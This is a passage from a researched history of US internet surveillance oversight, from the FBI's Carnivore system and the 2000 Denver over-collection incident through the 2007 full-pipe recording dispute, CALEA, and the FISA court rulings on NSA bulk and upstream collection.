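The FBI had already run a test much like test 9. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had sued for the FBI's records on Carnivore and published some of them the day before the institute finished its draft. One was a June 5, 2000, report on version 1.3.4. EPIC (2000) quoted the report's finding that an ordinary PC "could reliably capture and archive all unfiltered traffic" to its internal hard drive. The FBI had blacked out the speed at which the PC could do this. EPIC contrasted the finding with Kerr's testimony that Carnivore instantly "vaporized" everything outside the filter.

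Marcus Thomas, who headed the FBI's cybertechnology section and had approved the report, said the test was only meant to find Carnivore's "breaking point," according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI E-Mail Trap Far More Powerful Than Advertised*. In Nextgov's *Privacy group picks at Carnivore claims*, an FBI spokesman said he had not seen the document but believed it described a laboratory experiment without the filter. EPIC's Wayne Madsen rejected this explanation because the report mentioned a "real-world deployment."

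The FBI's explanation is more plausible. According to the passage that EPIC published, the FBI tested Carnivore on "a real world deployment [redacted] having recently come back from a deployment." The redacted text probably referred to the computer, which would mean that the FBI tested a machine that had returned from a case. The machine's hard drive held only 1.19 gigabytes and would have filled in about six minutes at the traffic rate that Smith and colleagues used as an example.

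The memo shows that Kerr had described how Carnivore behaved with its filters set, and that the FBI knew three months before his Senate testimony that Carnivore could also record without them. It is not evidence that the FBI recorded an ISP's entire traffic. In comments on the institute's draft, EPIC (2000) pointed out that agents could start a broad sweep on purpose if they could start one by mistake. Senators Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy asked the FBI's director for complete copies of the documents.

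The disk's limited size was a weak protection, and it became weaker as larger disks came on the market. Smith and colleagues calculated that on a link carrying 25 megabits per second, a two-gigabyte removable disk would fill in about 11 minutes, but a 60-gigabyte hard drive would last five to six hours.

### Denver, March 2000

By the time Kerr testified, Carnivore had collected the wrong people's email in at least one case. The FBI unit that investigated Osama bin Laden's network had obtained a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to monitor a suspect in a Denver investigation, and agents switched Carnivore on there on March 16, 2000. The public learned about the wrongly collected email only in May 2002, after a judge in EPIC's lawsuit ordered the FBI to search its files again.

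The main evidence is an internal FBI email sent on April 5, 2000, to Marion "Spike" Bowman, the FBI's associate general counsel for national security. EPIC's *FBI's Carnivore System Disrupted Anti-Terror Investigation* (2002) quoted the unnamed sender, who wrote that the software "did not work correctly" and picked up both the target's email and that of people the warrant did not cover. The FBI's technician "was apparently so upset that he destroyed all the E-Mail take," including the target's. According to AP's *E-Mail Flaws Hampered Terror Probe*, the sender also wrote that the technician had been working without supervision.

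The Justice Department office that oversaw such warrants was furious. Eggen's *‘Carnivore’ Glitches Blamed For FBI Woes* reports that one reason was that the FBI had allegedly not told the office Carnivore was still experimental. The memo's author added that the office saw a "pattern" in which the FBI could not manage its intelligence wiretaps. A law enforcement official told Eggen that this remark might refer to a separate problem with the sworn statements the FBI gave the court when applying for warrants, so it does not necessarily mean that Carnivore had failed repeatedly.

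FBI officials disputed much of the memo once it became public. In *Bin Laden Inquiry Was Hindered by F.B.I. E-Mail Tapping* (2002), an unnamed official told The New York Times that the ISP had given agents outdated settings for the tapped computers, and that the FBI had recovered the email and lost nothing. John Collingwood, an FBI spokesman, also blamed technical problems at the ISP. He told Eggen that the memo was wrong and that the email was still under seal at the court that had issued the warrant.

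These two accounts differ slightly, because if the FBI "recovered" the email, somebody had presumably deleted it, while Collingwood's version suggests that nobody had. Both accounts came two years after the event from an agency under heavy criticism. Still, the email may well have survived. The memo's author wrote only that the technician had "apparently" destroyed it, and may have heard this secondhand, while Collingwood made a specific claim that the court could have checked. Nobody seriously disputed that Carnivore had recorded people the warrant did not cover.

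Deleting everything would have broken the FBI's own rules. Henry Perritt, the law professor who had led the review team, told AP that agents were supposed to keep the whole collection so that a judge could examine it. EPIC's *Carnivore FOIA Documents*, an index of the released papers, lists two further FBI memos on legal questions about Carnivore, dated April 11 and 12, 2000. Under a memo from that week, AP reported, agents were to keep over-collected email under seal so that senior officials could work out what had gone wrong. EPIC reported that one FBI lawyer wrote that the agency had to "go out of our way" to avoid intercepting innocent people. The lawyer did not know how the FBI could test Carnivore without intercepting them, but thought it really needed to try.

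As far as the public record shows, Congress heard none of this at the July 2000 hearings. Larry Parkinson, the FBI's general counsel, testified that month that "We do not deploy (Carnivore) in a way that exceeds the court order" (Hopper, 2002, *Memo*). The Denver memo had gone to one of the FBI's associate general counsels three months earlier. Parkinson may not have known about it, but his assurance was wrong. Smith and colleagues did not mention Denver in their report either, although they praised the FBI for answering all their questions promptly and completely. They learned about past use largely from FBI documents and interviews, and laboratory tests could not have revealed a past mistake in the field.

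### Settings, software and operators

The tests and the Denver case involve wrong settings, faulty software and unaccountable operators, and each problem needs a different remedy.

When an agent enters the wrong settings, the filter works as configured, but the configuration does not match the court order. Test 9 is the extreme example. If the official who spoke to The New York Times was right, Denver is another, and it is harder to detect. The checks that Smith and colleagues recommended would catch an empty field but not an outdated address, which looks just like a current one. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the settings with the ISP's latest records or look at what the filter is collecting. Looking at it may mean reading a stranger's email, a problem the FBI's lawyer had noticed.

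Faulty software can over-collect even when the agent enters everything correctly. Examples are the ignored text filter, the field lengths in pen mode and the mishandled email commands. A judge who inspected only the saved settings would have found nothing wrong, because they matched the order. Finding such faults requires tests on many kinds of network, or outsiders who can read the code. The Denver memo seems to attribute the over-collection there to such a fault.

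When operators have no individual logins or audit trail, both problems can be impossible to diagnose. If the Denver technician did delete the entire collection, investigators would have had no data to compare with the settings and would have struggled to tell a bad address from a bug. They also could not have relied on Carnivore to show who had deleted the files or whether anybody had changed the filter beforehand. In this case, a colleague knew who the technician was and wrote to headquarters. If the technician had kept quiet, the over-collection might never have come to light.

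An audit trail would have made it harder to hide that Carnivore had recorded the wrong email, though it would not have prevented the mistake. It was probably the easiest of the major changes to make, since Windows already had separate user accounts and event logs that the FBI had chosen not to use. In 2001, Congress required some such records for pen/trap devices, but not for wiretaps. EPIC argued that even a good internal log would be no substitute for independent oversight, because the FBI would still be checking itself. AP reported that by the end of May 2002, almost eighteen months after the review, the FBI had not announced any changes to Carnivore.

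## 2001–2007: the end of Carnivore and the recording of whole network links

The FBI later said it had stopped using Carnivore in criminal cases before the Denver memo became public in May 2002. Agents had switched to commercial software and increasingly asked ISPs to carry out interceptions. In January 2007, a former Justice Department lawyer described full-pipe recording, in which agents recorded everything on a network link and picked out the target's data later. If he was right, the FBI had given up the capture limit that Donald Kerr had described to Congress.

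### A record for the judge

In October 2001, Congress addressed one of Carnivore's weaknesses, the lack of a log, by requiring agencies to keep a record for the court of how they used their own pen/trap devices on public packet networks. Under the U.S. Code (2013), the record must include the names of the officers involved, the length of each access and every change to the settings.

A judge with this record could see that an agent had chosen full mode under a pen/trap order, or had widened the filter on the third day. If data disappeared, as they may have in Denver, the judge would know who had been using the device. An outdated address or a software fault would be harder to spot because the settings would look correct. To find it, the judge would have to examine the collected data too. The judge gets the record only after the order has ended, which is too late to stop over-collection.

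The rule has two large gaps. It does not cover wiretap orders, and it does not apply when an ISP uses its own equipment. Both gaps became more important as the FBI changed its methods.

### How the FBI retired Carnivore

According to *FBIs Carnivore Is Toothless* (Carlson, 2005), Congress had ordered the FBI to report every year on its use of Carnivore. In January 2005, EPIC released two of these reports, dated February and December 2003. In them, the FBI told Congress that it had not used Carnivore, by then renamed DCS-1000, in fiscal 2002 or 2003, but had used commercial software five times in fiscal 2002 and eight times in fiscal 2003.

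The Register's *FBI retires Carnivore* (2005) broke these figures down. Agents had pen/trap orders in nine of the thirteen cases and wiretap orders in the other four, two in each year. Most of the pen/trap operations lasted sixty days or less, but one, in an investigation of alleged extortion and arson, ran from January 10 to August 26, 2002. The FBI gave no details of the four wiretaps because it considered those investigations sensitive.

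The reports covered only criminal cases in which the FBI used its own equipment. They left out interceptions that ISPs carried out for the FBI, and all espionage and international terrorism cases, so an intelligence wiretap like the one in Denver would not have appeared in them. Thirteen is therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the government could tell the real total.

In CBS News' *FBI Scraps Web Wiretap Software*, FBI spokesman Paul Bresson said the bureau had switched to commercial software because it cost less and had become better at copying one account without affecting other subscribers. In 2000, Donald Kerr had told Congress that Carnivore was "far better" than any commercial sniffer. Both men may have been right, since commercial products had had several years to improve. But the FBI did not name the products it was using, so outsiders could not test Bresson's claim as the reviewers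 had tested Kerr's.

Henry Perritt, who had led the review of Carnivore, told CBS News that he knew of no commercial wiretap software with audit features good enough to convince a judge that it had not captured innocent people's email. Carnivore had lacked those features too. The FBI had replaced a device that had known faults but was also the only one outside experts had examined.

Bresson also said that the FBI preferred to have ISPs conduct the interceptions. In Nextgov's *Carnivore no more*, he said that ISPs could now do this themselves and the FBI no longer needed "a Carnivore-like device." The change probably narrowed what the FBI collected, because an ISP that copies a single customer's mailbox does not have to give the government anyone else's mail. But it also reduced what the public could learn. Marcia Hofmann, a lawyer at EPIC, told Nextgov (2005) that the FBI had to report to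 Congress when it used Carnivore or something similar, and that less might become public when it went to the ISPs.

### What Ohm and Downing described

On January 26, 2007, Stanford's law school held a symposium on search and seizure in the digital age. The participants included Paul Ohm, a University of Colorado law professor and former trial attorney in the Justice Department's computer crime section, and Richard Downing, an assistant deputy chief of that section. Four days later, Declan McCullagh (2007) reported on their discussion in the CNET News article *FBI turns to broad new wiretap method*. He wrote that the FBI appeared to be putting the online activities of thousands of people at a time into databases, which agents could search by name, email address or keyword.

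According to Ohm, agents used full-pipe recording when they had a court order but the ISP could not isolate the target's IP address for technical reasons. McCullagh explained that they usually recorded at a router or switch inside the ISP's network, and could take either all the traffic or one type, such as email. Ohm told McCullagh by telephone after the symposium that full-pipe recording had become the default method of internet surveillance. He said that if the link carried many people's IP addresses, agents discarded the others "after the fact" rather than during recording.

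In the earlier example, agents have an order for the email of adam@mailserve.com. If configured correctly, Carnivore would have dropped Carol's message to Dan as it passed. Full-pipe recording saves the message to the government's disk along with everything else on the link. Software later reassembles the packets and an agent searches for Adam's address, so Carol's privacy depends on whether anyone also searches for hers.

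The method has an advantage for investigators. If agents in Denver had recorded the whole link and then discovered that they had the wrong address, they could have searched the recording again with the right one, which Carnivore did not allow. But they could also have searched it for an unrelated person.

Ohm's two statements seem to conflict, since he described full-pipe recording both as the default method and as one that agents save for technical emergencies. The statements are consistent if he was talking only about interceptions that agents carried out themselves. By 2005 the FBI left interceptions to the ISP where it could, so its agents would mostly have handled cases in which the ISP could not isolate the target. Full-pipe recording could have been the usual method in those cases but rare overall.

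### How strong is the evidence?

Justice Department spokesman Dean Boyd emailed a denial late on Tuesday, the day McCullagh's article appeared. CNET News' *Justice Department takes issue with Net-wiretapping report* (2007) printed it in full. Boyd called the article inaccurate and wrote, "Nothing has changed." He said the FBI recorded only the communications of court-approved targets, then sorted them into relevant and irrelevant material with the court's permission. On rare occasions, he wrote, technical obstacles forced the FBI to filter a large connection carrying many people's traffic, but automated filters kept only the target's data and "instantly and irreversibly deleted" the rest. He thought Ohm had misspoken or been misquoted.

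Boyd described much the same process as Donald Kerr had in 2000. Boyd's denial was specific, but he did not say what agents did if an automated filter could not pick out the target. McCullagh had also requested an interview and asked whether the "communications associated with court-approved targets" could ever include everything on a link, and whether the department regarded digital communications as a code or foreign language. Boyd replied that he had nothing more to offer.

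Orin Kerr, a law professor who had heard Ohm and Downing's exchange at Stanford, also doubted the article. In *Has the FBI Turned to a "Broad New Wiretap Method"?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that Ohm might have been talking about the ordinary sorting of a target's messages. He also wrote that the government obtained only 10 to 15 wiretap orders a year for the content of electronic communications, and that judges supervised these closely. He thought abuse was unlikely and called the story "much ado about nothing," but conceded that nobody could be entirely sure without all the facts.

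Orin Kerr's reading fits Downing's remarks better than Ohm's. McCullagh paraphrased Downing as saying that agents could legally record everything and sort through it later. But in the words McCullagh quoted directly, Downing said only that Congress had meant a certain exception to cover electronic wiretaps, which is compatible with sorting one target's mail. Ohm's quoted remark about other people's IP addresses is much harder to reconcile with Kerr's reading. The small number of orders is not very reassuring either, because ten orders for links that each served a thousand customers would cover ten thousand people.

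The confusion could also have come from the term "full-pipe". On the day the article appeared, an industry blogger pointed out in TMCnet's *FBI's Carnivore went quiet but methods under scrutiny again* (2007) that wiretap specialists used it to mean all the traffic on the connection to one target's home, not just that person's email or calls. But he did not think Ohm had meant this.

The story spread widely, but the retellings added no independent evidence. Techdirt's *FBI's Current Surveilliance Techniques Could Even Surpass Carnivore* (2007) summarized McCullagh's article the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI sucks in complete internet pipes in latest surveillance evolution* did too, adding without a source that the FBI had used an enhanced version of a commercial product called NarusInsight. Ohm had described a method and named no device, so his account gives no reason to think that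 a particular machine had succeeded Carnivore. McCullagh kept his opening claim when CNET updated the article at 10:07 on Tuesday night, about half an hour after it posted Boyd's denial.

Ohm had worked in the relevant section, spoke on the record and was fairly clear about what he meant, so agents had probably recorded shared links in at least some cases. The only evidence that this was their default method is his word, which conflicts with an official denial. The claim about "massive databases" covering thousands of people has the weakest support. McCullagh attributed it to current and former officials, but neither of the two he named gave a number in the remarks he quoted. No court record or government document confirming the practice seems to have become public since.

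### The legal dispute

Downing relied on an exception to Title III's minimization rule for an intercepted communication in "a code or foreign language." If no expert in the code or language is reasonably available during the interception, agents may minimize the communication as soon as practicable afterwards. Downing, who stressed that he was not speaking for the department, cited legislative history from the mid-1990s to argue that digital communications amounted to a code or foreign language.

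The exception dates from 1986, and the Senate committee that approved it explained it in *S. Rep. 99-541* (1986). The committee expected a translator or decoder to listen to the tapes, give investigators the relevant parts and preserve the rest in case a court wanted to hear them. For computers, it wrote that agents could not listen and decide when to stop, so they would have to minimize after recording. In its example, only the second and third of a page's five paragraphs were relevant, but agents would have to print and read the whole page before deleting anything.

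Downing was therefore right that Congress expected agents to sort electronic communications after recording them. But the committee's example concerned irrelevant parts of a transmission that agents were already entitled to intercept. It justifies recording all of Beth's note to Adam, including the part about her sister, but not Carol's message to Dan. Another weakness of the "code" argument is that the exception applies only when nobody can interpret the communication in time, and Carnivore had been reading the addresses on emails as they passed since the late 1990s.

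The main surveillance law of the mid-1990s does not help Downing either, although he may have been thinking of a different document. The U.S. House report on it, *Rept. 103-827* (1994), discussed offices that ran their own telephone exchanges, where the phone company might be unable to isolate one employee's communications. The committee warned against treating this as approval for tapping trunk lines, the shared lines that carry many people's traffic. It said courts should "scrutinize very carefully" any request to do so and make agencies specify how they would minimize, especially for email and faxes. Congress had anticipated taps on shared lines, but it expected agents to explain their plans to a judge first. Boyd said that courts explicitly authorized sorting after the fact, but he was referring to the target's own communications.

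Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had also attended the symposium. "What they're doing is intercepting everyone and then choosing their targets," he told McCullagh. He argued that the FBI was violating the Wiretap Act and the Fourth Amendment by collecting the communications of thousands of innocent people and "apparently storing" them indefinitely. Nobody had said how long the FBI kept the data, so his claim about indefinite storage was a guess. But if the recording of a whole link was the original recording under a wiretap order, Title III's sealing rule would seem to require agents to keep everyone's traffic for at least ten years.

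*Scott v. United States*, the 1978 case about Geneva Jenkins's telephone, gives Bankston some support. Justice Rehnquist excused the agents who had recorded all her calls, but he wrote that there could be "substantial doubts" about minimization if agents tapped a public telephone to catch one gambler and listened to every call regardless of who made it. An ISP's link is more like a public telephone than like Jenkins's. But Rehnquist was discussing a hypothetical case, so his remark did not bind other courts. The government could also argue that nobody listens to a packet that a computer stores and no agent ever opens, though this assumes that the use limit holds.

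It was unclear how strict the use limit would be. McCullagh asked whether agents could search a recorded link for evidence of unrelated offenses such as drug use, copyright infringement or tax crimes. He cited a 1978 decision, *U.S. v. Pine*, that let investigators keep listening to a tapped line when people discussed crimes the order did not name, and use those conversations as evidence. If courts applied the same reasoning to a full-pipe recording, agents with an order for Adam might be able to use whatever they came across about Carol.

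Few people were able to test these questions in court. Defendants could not use Title III to have email excluded from evidence, which the U.S. Senate report attributes to discussions with the Justice Department. Orin Kerr pointed out that the government had to notify third parties whose communications it intercepted. However, IITRI, the institute that reviewed Carnivore, understood that judges had to notify only the target and could choose whether to notify others whose messages agents had frequently intercepted. Carol would probably never learn that her message was on the disk. If she found out and sued, the agents could defend themselves by showing that they had relied on a court order in good faith.

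Ohm himself had doubts about whether full-pipe recording was constitutional. He also wondered whether Congress knew about it.

### Why agents might have stopped filtering

In 2000, the cost and speed of disks gave the FBI a practical reason to filter. IITRI could not generate enough traffic in its laboratory to make Carnivore drop packets, and concluded that the limit was how fast the device could write to disk. At the reviewers' example rate of 25 megabits per second, a day of traffic would take up 270 gigabytes, or 135 of Carnivore's two-gigabyte disks.

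In October 2001, a contributor to the NANOG mailing list, a discussion group for network operators, made a rough estimate that recording everything on one of the fastest trunk lines then in use would cost about $200 million a year. Such a line could carry about 10 gigabits per second, or around 40 million gigabytes a year, so the estimate works out at about $5 per gigabyte, including some equipment besides disks. The contributor thought the only feasible approach was to analyze the traffic as it passed and record the "interesting" parts.

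The table uses $5 for 2000–2001, though disks probably cost somewhat more in 2000. The later prices are round figures for ordinary hard drives, not a particular seller's quotes. All results assume that the link is always full, so they are upper limits.

| Year | Assumed price per gigabyte | One day at 25 megabits per second | One day at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | $5 | $1,350 | $54,000 |
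| 2007 | 30 cents | about $80 | about $3,200 |
| 2026 | 3 cents | about $8 | about $320 |

By 2007, the disks needed to record a small ISP's link for a thirty-day wiretap order would have cost about $2,400, down from about $40,000 in 2001. Even if the assumed prices are off by a factor of two, storage was no longer a serious obstacle on a link of that size.

But links were also getting faster. A day on a one-gigabit link in 2007 cost more to store than a day on a 25-megabit link had in 2001. Cheaper disks can therefore better explain full-pipe recording near the edge of a network, where a tap sees only some of the customers, than on a major trunk line. Commercial equipment was keeping up with some of the increase in speed. *Network Associates Buys "Better Carnivore"*, a 2002 post by ShaunC on the technology site Slashdot, summarized a CNET report on DragNet, a product that could log everything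 to disk at gigabit speeds. There is no evidence that the FBI bought it, but the post suggests that software for recording whole links was on the market.

Storage made full-pipe recording affordable, but Ohm said, plausibly, that agents used it because some ISPs could not isolate the target. In comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), EFF (2004) quoted an industry report from September 2000 in which the FBI admitted that Carnivore's filters might need updates "almost weekly" to keep up with new protocols. An FBI unit had also said it might be unrealistic for ISPs to develop their own filters. Recording everything gives agents time to work out how to decode a new messaging program.

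EFF also pointed out that a home or office router can give many computers a single public IP address, so the ISP cannot easily tell a suspect's packets from a roommate's. This would explain recording a whole household or office, but not thousands of unrelated customers. EFF had a reason to emphasize such problems, because it was trying to persuade the FCC that wiretap rules designed for telephones did not suit the internet. Its best evidence was that the FBI itself had made some of the admissions.

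Downing's reading of the law may have made agents more comfortable with recording first and sorting later, but it cannot explain why they started when they did. The exception he cited was already 14 years old when the FBI was promising Congress that Carnivore discarded everything outside its filter. Agents could have made the same legal argument then, but disks were still too expensive for that kind of recording.

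Outside scrutiny had also declined. Carnivore had been through congressional hearings and an outside review, and the FBI had to report on its use. By 2007, the FBI was using tools it would not name, and the 2001 record rule did not cover the wiretap orders that Ohm and Downing had discussed. Weaker scrutiny would have made it easier for agents to record whole links unnoticed, though it probably did not cause them to do so. It is also the main reason nobody can settle the disagreement between Ohm and Boyd.

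If Ohm was right, the most likely explanation is that some ISPs could not isolate a target's traffic, and cheap storage let agents record the whole link instead of dropping the case or building a better filter.

### The May 2007 deadline

Marc Rotenberg, the director of EPIC, suggested to McCullagh that the remedy was to make both the ISP and the government responsible for ensuring that agents received only what the court order allowed. The government was already moving partly in this direction for its own reasons.

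The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed by Congress in 1994, requires telephone companies to build networks in which they can isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to investigators while protecting the privacy of everyone else's. The House of Representatives report described these duties as "both a floor and a ceiling," meaning that the FBI should get no less access than before and no more. A company employee has to switch on any tap inside the company's premises, and agents may not do it themselves or by remote control. ABC News' *Inside DCSNet, the FBI's Nationwide Eavesdropping Network* reported that the target's data flowed to the FBI after the telephone carrier received a court order and turned on the tap.

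Congress had left ISPs out of CALEA. In March 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend the law to broadband companies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the FCC agreed in August 2005 because it considered broadband and certain internet telephone services replacements for older services already subject to wiretap rules. In May 2006, the FCC confirmed a compliance deadline of May 14, 2007. Soon afterwards, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to extend the law, as the law firm K&L Gates told its clients.

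By the deadline, providers had to be capable of "expeditiously isolating" a customer's communications, according to another law firm's notice, Davis Wright Tremaine's *VoIP and Broadband Internet Access Providers Face Approaching Compliance Deadlines Under CALEA* (2007). This requirement resembled James Dempsey's 2000 proposal that ISPs do the filtering instead of the FBI, but it also resembled the rule Senator Leahy had hoped to avoid, which would make every ISP pay for its own wiretap equipment.

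The blogger at TMCnet thought recording other customers' traffic might be necessary until ISPs complied with CALEA, but not afterwards. He noted that an ISP has to know who its customers are because it bills them. If he was right, full-pipe recording was a temporary response to missing equipment, and the CALEA deadline would remove most of the need for it within four months of McCullagh's article.

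EFF had opposed the extension, partly for security reasons, even though it could make full-pipe recording less common. Wiretap equipment inside every ISP would give attackers a new target, and the ISP's staff could misconfigure or abuse it. EFF also warned that tools for singling out one person's communications would be especially attractive to anyone who wanted to spy on that person. These risks are real, but isolation equipment mainly endangers people whom somebody has a reason to target, whereas full-pipe recording exposes everyone on a link to the government.

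CALEA also left gaps. It applied to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connected to the public telephone network, but not to private networks. It required ISPs to be able to isolate a target's traffic, but did not expressly forbid agents from recording a whole link. ISPs now did the filtering, so neither the 2001 record rule nor the FBI's reports on its own devices would show whether the filtering was correct.

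Still, the May 2007 deadline weakened the best excuse for full-pipe recording, which was that the ISP could not separate Adam's traffic from Carol's. Under *Scott*, courts ask whether an interception was reasonable given what the agents knew at the time. An agent who recorded everyone on a compliant ISP's link after the deadline would have had to explain why the ISP's own equipment was not good enough.

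## 2004–2019: court-approved filters in US intelligence collection

Nobody outside the government could check what FBI agents recorded from shared links in 2007. Much more is known about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for foreign intelligence. Several of its largest programs needed approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and the government later declassified many of the rulings. The court approved each program for a limited period, so government lawyers had to keep returning to explain what NSA was doing. But the judges usually heard only from the government. They needed correct descriptions of the programs to set sensible limits, and the government often gave them incorrect ones.

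### Internet addressing data in bulk

In 2004, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed NSA to collect addressing data about internet messages in bulk under a pen/trap order, which normally covers one person's line or account. In her *Opinion and Order*, she reasoned that the definition Congress adopted in 2001 did not tie a pen register to an individual user. She acknowledged that this allowed an "exceptionally broad form of collection" and that the older wording might have led to the opposite result. According to Georgetown Law's summary, she also accepted that NSA would collect data about people in the United States whom the FBI was not investigating.

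Her order had a capture limit and a use limit. NSA could collect only certain listed types of data. Analysts could start a search of the data only from an account they reasonably suspected of links to a targeted terrorist group. A designated official had to approve before NSA gave another agency information about an American.

NSA broke the capture limit before the first order expired, as Judge John Bates recounted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of July 2010. NSA officials who understood the order had failed to explain it to the people carrying it out. The government blamed poor management and a lack of internal checks. It also passed on an assurance from NSA's director that the agency had collected only the listed types of data, which was untrue. NSA could not separate the lawful records from the unlawful ones, so it closed the full database to analysts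 and rebuilt their search databases from unaffected sources. The court then required NSA's lawyers to inspect a sample of the data at least twice every ninety days.

These spot checks missed a much larger problem. In January 2009, the government admitted that NSA had been searching a separate database of telephone records using unapproved numbers. Judge Reggie Walton ordered the agency to look for similar problems in the internet program, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse recounts. NSA found that its analysts had started searches from unapproved email accounts, and that 47 analysts at other agencies had used a database containing information about Americans that nobody had approved sharing with them. Bates later concluded that NSA had "simply ignored" the rule about approving such disclosures.

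NSA finished an end-to-end review of the program in August 2009, and the government assured the court that the equipment had only ever collected authorized data. Soon afterwards, lawyers in NSA's Office of General Counsel discovered that the agency had been collecting unauthorized types of data continuously since 2004. The problem affected "virtually every" record, so checking almost any record against the court's list should have exposed it. The Office of General Counsel had itself been responsible for the spot checks. Vice's *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law* put the number of checks at roughly 25, although two every ninety days would have come to more than 30.

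The government never fully explained how so many checks had failed. It said that NSA had not described the technical requirements accurately to the court. If so, the people checking the data may have compared it with what NSA's engineers thought the court had approved, rather than with the order. Bates suspected the same poor communication and management as in 2004, and wrote that NSA's overseers had failed to do their job effectively.

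NSA stopped receiving the data, and its authority lapsed in the fall of 2009. Walton barred analysts from using the stored records except to counter an imminent threat to life. But in 2010 the government asked to restart the program with considerably more types of data, and Bates approved most of them. He also removed the cap on how many analysts could run searches. In exchange, approval to search from a particular account would expire after 180 days for an American and a year for anyone else. Earlier approvals had lasted until somebody withdrew them.

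So the government won broader authority after five years of violating the limits of its narrower one. But the program ended in 2011, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)*. Bates had allowed it to continue, so the government probably ended it by choice. NSA may still have obtained similar data afterward, since it was also collecting internet traffic under other legal authorities.

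### Bundled messages on the internet backbone

One of those authorities was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each person. Instead, the court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling their communications, normally once a year.

NSA obtained most of this material from ISPs, but about 9 percent came from "upstream collection." This meant intercepting traffic on the internet's backbone, the high-capacity links between large networks. NSA selected messages using identifiers such as a target's email address. It collected messages to or from the address, and messages "about" the target, which contained the address in their text.

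On May 2, 2011, the government told the court that NSA's equipment recorded "transactions," groups of packets that a computer handles together, rather than selecting individual messages. The equipment generally could not distinguish transactions containing one message from those containing many.

Suppose Carol opened her webmail and a server abroad sent ten messages to her screen in one bundle. If one of them mentioned a target's address, NSA would record all ten, including a private message from Dan. NSA's filter was supposed to exclude purely American traffic, but it checked the IP addresses at the two ends of a connection. Because the server was abroad, the filter would let the bundle through even though Carol and Dan were both in the United States.

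The government had told the court since 2006 that upstream collection picked up only individual messages. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, Bates counted this as the third substantial misrepresentation about a major program that the government had disclosed in less than three years. The other two concerned the internet addressing data and the telephone records.

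To find out how many domestic messages it was collecting, NSA manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions it had collected in the first half of 2011. About nine in ten contained a single message. The other 5,081 were bundles of several messages, and ten of these included at least one wholly domestic message, with the sender and all recipients in the United States. From this, NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles with wholly domestic messages a year. The range was wide because the estimate was based on only ten cases, and NSA could not classify another 224 bundles.

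NSA had not looked for domestic messages among the single-message transactions. It told the court only that they should be no more common there than in the bundles. Bates therefore applied the rate found in the bundles, 10 out of 5,081 (0.197 percent), to about 11.9 million single messages. He estimated around 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

When the government released the ruling in August 2013, The Japan Times (2013) reported that NSA might have been collecting up to 56,000 domestic communications a year, which is the sum of the upper figures for bundles and single messages. The newspaper attributed the total to NSA's estimates, but most of it was Bates's upper limit for messages that nobody had checked. The total could still undercount domestic messages, because a single bundle could contain several. It also left out Americans' messages to or from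 people abroad. Bates thought NSA was collecting tens of thousands of these that had no direct connection to a target.

Bates accepted that the bundles contained valuable intelligence and that NSA had no feasible way to record only the relevant messages. He did not order NSA to stop recording them, but he rejected its plan for handling them afterwards. Under that plan, an analyst who found nothing useful in a bundle would have to delete it only if a domestic message was immediately apparent. Otherwise the bundle would stay in the database for at least five years, with no mark to warn the next analyst. Bates wrote that this approach tended "to maximize the retention" of irrelevant information, and he ruled that it violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

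The government had thirty days to fix the problem. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2012, new rules took effect on October 31, 2011. They required NSA to store the riskiest bundles separately until a specially trained analyst had checked them for domestic messages, and to delete any bundle in which it recognized one. If a message in a bundle was to or from an American but had nothing to do with a target, analysts could use it only to protect someone's life. NSA also cut the normal retention period from five years to two. The court approved the rules on November 30.

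These rules did not cover what NSA had already collected. A federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly use information from unauthorized electronic surveillance, and Bates asked whether the statute applied to the older data. The government argued that it did not. But in April 2012 NSA told the court that it had decided to delete all the upstream data it could identify from before October 31, 2011. It finished the deletion that year. Some data may have survived in databases where NSA could no longer tell how the data had been obtained.

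### The end of "about" collection

The new rules did not settle whether scanning so many messages was acceptable. Robert Litt, the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, argued that people suffer no actual harm if a computer searches their messages and no human sees them. Cindy Cohn, who ran EFF and represented people suing over upstream collection, replied in *Protecting the Fourth Amendment in the Information Age* (2016) that copying a message is already a seizure and scanning its text is already a search. She argued that Litt's theory would allow the government to monitor everything a person did, as long as humans saw only what the software flagged. She also objected to relying on secret agency procedures that nobody outside could test.

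Cohn's argument is stronger against "about" collection than against a device that reads only addresses, because the NSA had to search the text of strangers' messages to find a target's address. Her objection to copying would also apply to Carnivore. Litt's distinction between a computer searching messages and a person reading them protects people only if analysts obey the rules.

From 2011, NSA barred analysts from searching upstream data for a known American's name, address or other identifier. In October 2016, three months after Cohn's essay appeared, the government told the court that analysts had broken this rule much more often than it had previously reported. NSA's inspector general had found violations in the first three months of 2015, and the agency's compliance office had found more in later periods.

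Judge Rosemary Collyer described the causes in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017). NSA mainly blamed human error, but some of its search tools included upstream data unless an analyst remembered to opt out. Similarly, leaving a filter field empty in Carnivore widened what it collected. NSA also did not have a full list of the systems that could search the data, and its audit system did not cover all of them.

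Collyer accused NSA of an institutional "lack of candor" for not mentioning the internal reviews at an earlier hearing. She twice postponed her decision on the program's annual renewal, the second time until April 28, 2017, rather than May 26 as the government had requested. Collection continued during the delays because the previous year's approval stayed in force, according to ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*. But NSA still had to satisfy her before she would approve the new rules.

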